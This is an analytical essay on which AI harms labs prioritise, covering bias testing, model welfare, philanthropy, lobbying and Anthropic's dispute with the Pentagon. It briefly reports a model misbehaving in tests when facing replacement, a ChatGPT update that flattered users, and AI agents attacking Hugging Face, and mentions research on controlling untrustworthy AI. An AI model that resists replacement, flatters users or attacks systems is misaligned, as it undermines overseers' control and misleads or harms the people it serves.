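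Companies have also paused or withdrawn features over harms outside the frameworks. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot flatter users too much. OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. Both companies acted after public ridicule or complaints, which fits the commercial view.

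### Bias and privacy work at the labs

Labs have kept testing for bias even though bias can't trigger their safety frameworks. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the 2022–2025 technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. They found that developers treated discrimination and hate speech as a main concern from the start, while cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Any mention of a risk counted, so the results don't show how much work developers did on it.

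Anthropic and OpenAI reported results from a bias test called BBQ in 2025 system cards. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The question doesn't include enough information to tell, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. Recent models get most such questions right, which is reassuring about crude stereotypes but is weak evidence about how fairly a model would rank a thousand job applicants.

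In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to decide 70 kinds of cases, such as whether to approve a loan, and changed only the applicant's age, sex or race. In some settings, the model favored women and people who weren't white, and disfavored people over 60. Telling the model not to discriminate greatly reduced these differences.

In a 2024 OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies to real requests when the user's name was changed. They used another model to check whether differences in the replies reflected harmful stereotypes. The differences did so in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some tasks with older models. Even the lower rate could affect many people, because hundreds of millions use ChatGPT.

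In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of political bias. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help with the same issue from the left and from the right, and gave Google's Gemini a slightly higher score than its own model. President Trump had recently ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral AI models. The timing suggests that customers and politics can lead labs to give a kind of bias higher priority. Personal exposure is a poor explanation for the labs' attention to political bias, because the complaints came mainly from conservatives, who are probably a minority at these labs.

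Privacy research also has commercial and legal motives. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small model trained with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no single passage in the training data can affect the model much. This makes it hard for the model to leak someone's personal details. Strauss and colleagues link Google DeepMind's work on privacy and security to its need to sell secure cloud services. According to Delaney and colleagues, research on making models forget information first attracted interest partly because European law gives people a right to have their data erased. None of this research protects a protester from a police camera, so a lab can do a lot of it while doing little about surveillance.

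### Harms that could reach developers

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that labs' technical documents gave much less attention to people losing their skills or becoming dependent on a chatbot than to discrimination or weapons. Developers use AI constantly, so if they prioritized risks to themselves, we would expect these harms to get more attention. Research on them was also rare. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences concerned cognitive or mental health, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found none on the loss of skills in any year they searched.

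Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including regulation, profit and the difficulty of detecting slow harm in a single conversation. Profit is probably the strongest for chatbots, because a company that encouraged people to put its product away would lose some of their business. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this explanation is their own reasoning, which they did not test.

Anthropic has begun to study the loss of skills, starting with people much like its own staff. In an experiment it published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar coding tool. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. The choice of programmers fits the view that companies prioritize risks their own staff face, but the researchers may also have chosen them because they are among Claude's heaviest users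 and a coding quiz is easy to mark.

### The welfare of AI models

Some lab researchers study a harm that could never happen to them, the possible suffering of AI models. If models can suffer, a lab may be running millions of copies of something it can hurt. Nobody knows whether they can, but Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to research the question in 2024 and announced a research program on it in April 2025.

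The work has led to small changes in the company's products. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model tended to avoid harmful tasks and showed what looked like distress when users kept asking for them. That August, Anthropic let the model end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November, it promised to preserve its released models for as long as the company exists and to interview each one about its preferences before retiring it.

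Researchers at Google have also looked for signs that models have something like feelings. Keeling and Street (2024), working with colleagues at the London School of Economics and elsewhere, had several models play a game in which the highest-scoring choice came with a stated amount of pain. Some models made that choice when the stated pain was mild but gave up points to avoid it when it was severe. A model could behave this way without feeling anything, because its training data includes many descriptions of people avoiding pain.

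The simplest version of the exposure view can't explain this research. The severity view explains it more easily, because many effective altruists already cared about animals and other beings whose suffering people tend to overlook. But in 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on model welfare premature and dangerous.

This example is limited evidence. Silva and Oduro found just one paper on AI welfare among 2,182 on safety, and a lab gives up little by letting a model end a few abusive conversations. Anthropic also gave a safety reason for its promises to retired models, because Claude had sometimes misbehaved in tests when it faced replacement. Treating models kindly might therefore protect people, including developers, and might also please customers who have grown fond of Claude.

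Research on model welfare is also weaker evidence against the idea that sheltered people overlook harms they never encounter. Many developers talk to an AI model all day but may never meet a claims clerk who lost a job to it. If they care most about what is familiar, they could well notice signs of distress in Claude before they notice them in the clerk.

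## What labs and their funders pay for, lobby for and say

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but they have not decided whether the money will go to preventing extinction, helping laid-off workers or something unrelated to AI. The pledged shares were worth about $112 billion when the company went public. Their value depends on the market, and in October, before the shares had a public price, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated it at about $30 billion less. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell or donate all their shares.

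### Promises and payments

Other donors have announced smaller sums with clearer purposes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, pays for much of the independent research on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The MacArthur Foundation and nine other American foundations formed Humanity AI in 2025 to give ordinary people a stake in AI's future.

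| Donor | Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI | $36 million | Grant made |
| Coefficient Giving | AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries | $10–30 million | Offer; applications closed in August 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience", mainly against catastrophic risk | Over $130 million | Grants close to final when announced |
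| OpenAI Foundation | Community groups exploring AI | $50 million | Recipients named in October 2026 |
| Humanity AI | Mainly distributed harms | $500 million over five years | First $18 million in grants by May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Advocacy for AI safeguards | $40 million | Donations made |
| Anthropic | Research on AI and jobs | $200 million | Commitment |
| Anthropic's founders | Undecided | About $112 billion | Revocable pledge |

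Without the founders' pledge, these sums come to about $206 million for catastrophic risk and at least $760 million for distributed harms. But $500 million of the larger figure comes from foundations that don't run labs, and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants mostly help charities and local newspapers try AI. If those two items are excluded, the totals are about equal. The table also covers only recent announcements, and Coefficient Giving has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety since 2015.

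Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have little personal reason to fear malaria, yet they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars fighting it and other diseases in poor countries, so they don't ignore every harm that can't reach them. Coefficient Giving is now applying the same concern to AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's offer of $10–30 million for research and policy work on how AI affects people's health and wellbeing.

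The severity view explains these choices better. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favors causes such as AI safety and global health. A donor who ranks causes by lives saved per dollar will probably put wrongful arrest below both, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. If the founders keep their promise, their grants could show whether they rank causes this way.

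The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, and gave away about $41 million that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the figures from a New York Times report on its tax filing. The Foundation gave away about 0.025% of its year-end assets, though this comparison is a little unfair because it started the year with only $14 million and got its huge stake in OpenAI in late October. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. Its giving has since sped up. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

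In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the Foundation's chair, lists disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs as its main subjects, and repeats an earlier promise of $25 billion for disease and resilience. The resilience program covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, control of AI models and effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought benefiting society depended mainly on aligning AI, and that the Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

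The first disease on Taylor's list is Alzheimer's, and money can't reliably protect anyone from it. This fits the idea that donors favor problems that could affect them. But Alzheimer's also ruins millions of lives, and a treatment discovered with AI would be excellent publicity for OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes puts their value on November 23 at about $74 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could pay for. It says the company keeps safety research in-house because that work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. Comparing donations therefore understates how much labs spend on catastrophic risk, since they pay for that research out of their ordinary budgets. Labs may fund work on job loss through charity partly because they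 earn nothing by preventing it.

About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a donation program. The company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge, so a long-serving employee who promises 1,000 shares can direct 4,000 to charity. Many employees can't give most of their shares until spring. Those who use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout rule, can then wait as long as they like to pass the money on to charities. Little of the company's new wealth has reached charities so far. Anthropic promised $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to groups including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy program. Gifts like these do some good and help a company get along with its neighbors, but they reveal little about which AI risks it takes seriously.

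Independent safety research may soon depend heavily on this wealth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, already relies on Coefficient Giving. A donor who holds lab shares would have a financial interest in the results of the research they fund, because they could lose money if it leads to strict regulation. This wouldn't necessarily influence their grants.

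The two camps of donors overlap. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also supported the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 for outside research on the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at just over $10 million. Anthropic alone has given four times as much to one advocacy group.

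### What labs disclose about their own budgets

Labs say far less about their internal spending. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in making models safe, but gives no figure. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was more specific, but insiders say the company didn't keep it.

The available staffing figures are hard to compare. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's main team on catastrophic risk wrote that it had grown by 39% the previous year. When asked for the team's size, Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, said that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. He didn't give a number for staff who work on fairness or privacy. Microsoft reported the same year that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time, but it didn't say how many studied discrimination and how many studied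 weapons.

California and New York now make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, but neither state requires them to say how many people or computer chips they assign to each risk.

### Bills and laws

Labs have left a clearer record in legislatures. The table lists some of the main legislative fights of 2025 and 2026 and shows which of the four harms (extinction, job loss, discrimination and surveillance) each measure addressed.

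| Measure | Harms | What labs wanted |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, law since September 2025 | Extinction and other catastrophes | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Google wanted one national standard. |
| New York's RAISE Act, law since December 2025 | Extinction and other catastrophes | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version. Google wanted one national standard. |
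| Ten-year federal ban on most state AI laws, rejected in July 2025 | Would have blocked state laws on all four | Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI and Google wanted federal rules to override state ones. |
| Illinois' SB 3444, 2026 | Limits liability for catastrophes | OpenAI supported it. Anthropic opposed it. |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | Extinction and other catastrophes; would override some state laws | Anthropic circulated it in Congress. |

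SB 53 requires large developers to have safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic said the bill would write into law what careful companies already did, so complying would cost Anthropic little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's strictest duties. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. But captured regulators would be expected to hold back startups, and the strictest duties apply to the biggest companies, including Anthropic, rather than to startups.

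OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's RAISE Act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed to weaken it. The legislature had passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had complained that the original fines could punish small companies for technical mistakes. A lab that cared only about preventing catastrophe might have preferred the larger fines.

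The Illinois bill is the hardest to explain by developers' fear for their own lives, because it would protect labs from liability even for disasters that could kill developers. It would apply when a lab's model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as long as the lab had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks, let people and businesses keep using AI, and help avoid a patchwork of state rules. But protection from liability is also valuable to a company, and the commercial view predicts that a lab would ask for it.

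Anthropic has been more consistent, but its private proposal was milder than its public ones. In July Anthropic (2026) argued that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine the companies and eventually block models that pose "a serious risk of catastrophic harm". It called its framework the strongest policy proposal from any lab or policymaker. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would not require outside model evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

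A risk can be serious without being imminent. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years would meet the standard Anthropic set in public, but perhaps not the one in its draft. Anthropic may have softened the bill to win votes or to protect its own releases. It conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That wording also matters for distributed harms, because states have passed most of the American laws specifically about biased algorithms and facial recognition.

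Labs have campaigned less visibly on bills about those harms. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes separate proposals on unemployment, from wage insurance to a basic income, but offering to help fund such measures is different from backing a particular bill.

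### Campaign money

People who work at labs are funding both sides of the fight over AI regulation. Executives from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter rules, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife are among its biggest donors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after sending $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

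On the other side, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A quarter of it came from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in July. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that the group wants AI companies to reveal more about their work and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. When Anthropic announced its first donation, it listed job growth and child protection among the aims of good policy. Its July announcement focused on testing, audits, security and keeping advanced chips from rivals.

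The two groups spent money on opposite sides of the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, in Manhattan. By February Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The network's ads criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the government find and deport immigrants. Leading the Future, which wants less AI regulation, evidently expected surveillance to worry Manhattan's Democrats more than his AI law would.

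Anthropic says Public First Action can't use the company's donations to influence elections. The restriction has limited effect because a group that receives $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

The commercial view explains these donations less well than it seems to. Lighter rules would help both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Anthropic is paying for stricter ones. It may expect to gain from rules that it finds easier to follow than its rivals do, but it has also made powerful enemies in Washington. Personal exposure can't explain the disagreement either, since Brockman and Anthropic's founders are all billionaires who would die in the same catastrophe.

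### What leaders say

In May 2023 the heads of all three labs signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which named no other harm from AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. Two weeks earlier, Altman had spoken to a Senate committee about job losses and election manipulation as well as the dangers of more powerful models. He could seem to care only about extinction to someone who saw just the statement, or mainly about elections to someone who saw just certain clips from the hearing. The essays in the next table are also selected examples, so they show what leaders have said but not how often they say it.

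| Statement | Catastrophe | Job loss | Discrimination | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not a main subject | Yes |
| Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI* | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Amodei's essay goes well beyond extinction, partly because an essay has room for more subjects than a one-sentence statement. He warns that governments could use AI to watch and control their citizens. In a passage that Fore quotes, he also fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He adds that those who profit from AI should give away both their wealth and their power. He is one of the people who would benefit most from this concentration, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his warning, although the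 warning also makes him and his company look responsible.

Discrimination is the harm these essays neglect. In a 2024 essay, Amodei treated bias mainly as something good AI could help courts reduce. Leaders may overlook discrimination because they rarely suffer it, as the exposure view predicts. They may also think it kills too few people to matter as much as a pandemic, or worry about lawsuits. The Trump administration's hostility to rules on algorithmic discrimination gives them another reason not to discuss it.

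Coxon's resignation in September 2026 started a much less careful argument. His post accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" and had more than 110 million views within days, Axios reported. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people saw Hubinger's comments as either a blunder or an advertisement for Anthropic before it sold shares.

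Hubinger's admission was probably not advertising. A company that sells itself as careful gains little when its own expert says it can't solve its biggest safety problem. The warnings also encouraged politicians who want to restrict the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". But Hubinger and Coxon spoke for themselves, and researchers could be sincerely afraid while the people who decide what the company does are more calculating.

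Readers outside the labs may also have taken the numbers too literally. Axios notes that researchers sometimes use a figure such as 10% to express deep uncertainty, but most people hear a measured probability, as if an airline had announced that one flight in ten would crash. A researcher who gives a high figure does not necessarily work full-time on reducing the risk.

### Whether money, lobbying and speech agree

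Anthropic treats catastrophic risk as urgent in its leaders' statements, its lobbying and its donations to advocacy groups, and it also pays for research on job loss. This consistency fits the severity view best, especially since supporting regulation has made Anthropic enemies in the government. The exceptions, such as its objection to New York's fines and its cautious draft bill, mostly concern how much power a regulator would have over Anthropic itself, so commercial interests explain them better.

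The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Altman signed the extinction statement, and the OpenAI Foundation is paying for work on pandemics and on control of AI models. Yet the company supported limits on its liability for mass deaths, and its president helps fund the campaign against stricter rules. Fear of extinction could explain only the first two choices. Commercial interests could explain all four if the Foundation's grants count as good publicity. That view of the grants may be too cynical, since the people who award them don't run the company day to day, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

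Personal exposure is most useful for explaining why labs' donations, lobbying and leaders' essays give little attention to discrimination. But the foundations behind Humanity AI do fund work on such harms, even though their trustees and executives are also mostly wealthy professionals with little to fear from police cameras. These foundations don't sell AI models, and they were funding civil rights or anti-poverty groups long before ChatGPT. If people with little exposure to discrimination can make it a priority at a foundation, such people could do so at a lab too, so something besides their lack of exposure must be stopping them.

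## Job loss and surveillance as two tests

Developers' exposure to job loss has risen sharply within a decade. In 2016 no AI system could write useful software, but by August 2025 Anthropic's engineers were using Claude in more than half of their work. If developers pay more attention to harms that could affect them, labs should have paid more attention to job loss as AI got better at programming. In the weighted-loss model, a half-selfish developer more than doubles the priority of job loss once programmers' own jobs are threatened, while an impartial developer hardly changes that priority.

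Surveillance is a useful test because Anthropic risked billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 by refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Essays and donations usually cost a lab much less, so they are weaker evidence of what it would give up to prevent a harm.

### When labs began to study job loss

Sam Altman was interested in job loss long before AI could replace programmers. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, he announced that Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, would fund a study of basic income, a regular payment without conditions. The study eventually gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 people $50 a month. According to the 2024 results, people who got the larger payments worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than those who got $50. This result helps predict how people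 would respond to a basic income, but not how many would need one.

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, which he thought could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Three months later GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. Altman probably knew Copilot was coming, but he had already been interested in basic income for five years, and he was a rich investor with no programming job to lose.

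*GPTs are GPTs*, a March 2023 paper by OpenAI researcher Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. Anthropic later used the paper's ratings to calculate observed exposure. Higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

Anthropic began regular research on AI's economic effects in February 2025 with its Economic Index, which sorts Claude conversations by the kind of work they involve. Two weeks later it released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. In March Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a warning he repeated in his January 2026 essay.

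The table compares these dates with progress in AI coding and with Pew Research Center's polls on whether Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI.

| Date | Attention to job loss | AI coding | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Altman announces a basic-income study | Not yet useful | No comparable figure |
| March 2021 | Altman's essay | Copilot is three months away | 37% (November 2021) |
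| March 2023 | OpenAI's paper on occupations | Chatbots write short programs | 38% in December 2022, 52% by August 2023 |
| February–May 2025 | Anthropic's index and Amodei's warning | Agents start to edit whole projects | 50% (June 2025) |

Altman's interest came before the coding tools and the public's alarm. Anthropic's research and warnings came two years after the jump in public concern, just as AI agents were taking over much of its own engineers' work. That timing fits the exposure view. But a model that can write software can also draft contracts and answer customers' emails, so the danger to other people's jobs was growing at the same time. Anthropic also had far more conversations to study in 2025 than in 2023, which may also help explain the timing of its research.

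Economists outside the labs changed their minds too. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes economists who now want governments to consider how to help displaced workers. They became worried without working at a lab, but they may also be personally exposed, since AI can do much of an economist's job.

Amodei's finances hardly depended on whether AI could program, so self-interest doesn't explain his warning. He may have noticed the danger by watching what happened to the engineers around him, or he may just have expected faster progress than most people did. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists in a recent survey forecast nothing close to his unemployment figures, even when asked to assume rapid AI progress.

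### Measuring job loss and limiting it

A study of which jobs AI can do is useful to workers who might lose those jobs, but it can also help an AI lab sell its models. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test that compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. A claims clerk could see a high score on office work as a warning, even as her manager sees a reason to buy the model.

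Research that makes the product look harmful is less useful to the company. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic downsides, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing conflict between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had widened the team's work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. If the former employees are right, commercial pressure limited the research at a time when developers had become more exposed to automation. The exposure view would predict more research at that point.

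Cunningham later helped organize a public statement on AI and the economy, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In July 2026, the signatories, including more than 200 economists, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, Lichtenberg (2026) reports. So did OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, though Silicon Canals notes that they signed as individuals, not for their companies.

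The statement, as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people, but it doesn't commit any lab to anything. One organizer, the economist Anton Korinek, compared the situation to driving in fog, which is a fair reason to avoid detailed promises. Still, a lab gives up much less by endorsing a statement about that uncertainty than by turning away a customer.

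In the May 2025 interview, Amodei suggested that governments might take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest. In an invented example, the insurer pays a lab $200,000 a year for a model that replaces thirty-four clerks who each earned $45,000. The tax would raise $6,000 a year from that payment, or about $176 for each clerk. A larger tax could do more, and other customers' payments would add to the fund, but 3% of a lab's revenue can't make up for lost wages when the model is much cheaper than the people it replaces.

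Labs have also offered training. In September 2025 OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. This could help some of the clerks find work, and it would also teach millions of people to use AI products like OpenAI's. No lab is known to have refused to sell a model because the buyer planned layoffs.

Someone who ranks harms by severity could defend a lab that helps an insurer automate jobs. Automation can make goods cheaper and raise living standards, so a government that taxes the gains and supports the people who lose out may do more good than a lab that tries to prevent the layoffs. If only one lab refused, the insurer would go to a competitor. These are good arguments for public policy, but labs that accept them don't have to give up any revenue until a government acts.

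### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

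That fall the Pentagon planned to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits a lot of surveillance. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Studying millions of such records by hand would require too many staff, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life at very large scale.

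Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the court's account, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

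Amodei publicly refused on February 26. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the Pentagon would have lost little in practice by accepting the limits. Hegseth mainly objected to letting a private company set them.

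On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the following week. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the measures. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked them in March and ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that on March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here." In Washington, an appeals court upheld the parallel designation 2–1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's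 worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during military operations. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after the military deploys it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20.

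The refusal was expensive, though nobody outside the company can say exactly how much it cost. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full restrictions could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was suing over its losses, so it had a reason to estimate them generously. But Hegseth had spelled out the threat three days before the deadline, so Anthropic knew about it when it refused.

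The refusal also brought some commercial benefits. Within days Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and backing down could have lost Anthropic customers and staff because it advertises its caution. But Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits in advance, and it had good reason to expect losses from refusing. The decision is consistent with the commercial view, but someone who held that view would not have predicted it with much confidence.

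### Whom Anthropic's limits protect

Anthropic did not object to military AI or surveillance in general. Its limits were narrow, and they protected some people much better than others.

| Use of Claude | People most at risk | Anthropic's position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Americans, including many of its staff | Opposed on principle |
| Lawful foreign intelligence | People abroad, including some lab staff | Supported |
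| Partly autonomous weapons | Enemy soldiers and nearby civilians | Supported |
| Fully autonomous weapons | The same people, and US troops if a weapon fails | Opposed until reliable and properly supervised |

The exposure view explains this pattern well. Anthropic objected most firmly to domestic surveillance, which could harm its own American employees. Its objection to autonomous weapons, which mostly threaten strangers, was temporary, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Neither limit protected foreigners whose messages an American agency wanted to read.

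There are other reasons to treat surveillance of Americans differently from surveillance of foreigners. American law already gives Americans more protection from surveillance, and an intelligence agency would be unlikely to buy a model that it couldn't use for foreign intelligence. A government can also imprison its own citizens or rig their elections more easily than it can do the same to people abroad, so someone who feared a permanent dictatorship would worry most about surveillance at home. Amodei's January essay, which Lin's order quotes, warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The severity view can explain why Anthropic put Americans first without assuming that its staff were thinking of themselves.

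Avoiding surveillance of oneself is also a poor reason to give up so much money. Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and the dispute lowers their value by 1%. She loses $100,000, but her chance of being watched hardly changes, because the Pentagon can buy a similar model from another lab. She would gain more by letting Anthropic accept the contract and spending some of the money on a privacy lawyer. If her exposure influenced her, it probably did so by making domestic surveillance easy to imagine.

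### What other labs signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the deal protected the same limits, but critics found loopholes in the wording, and Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans but, like Anthropic's limit, did not cover foreigners.

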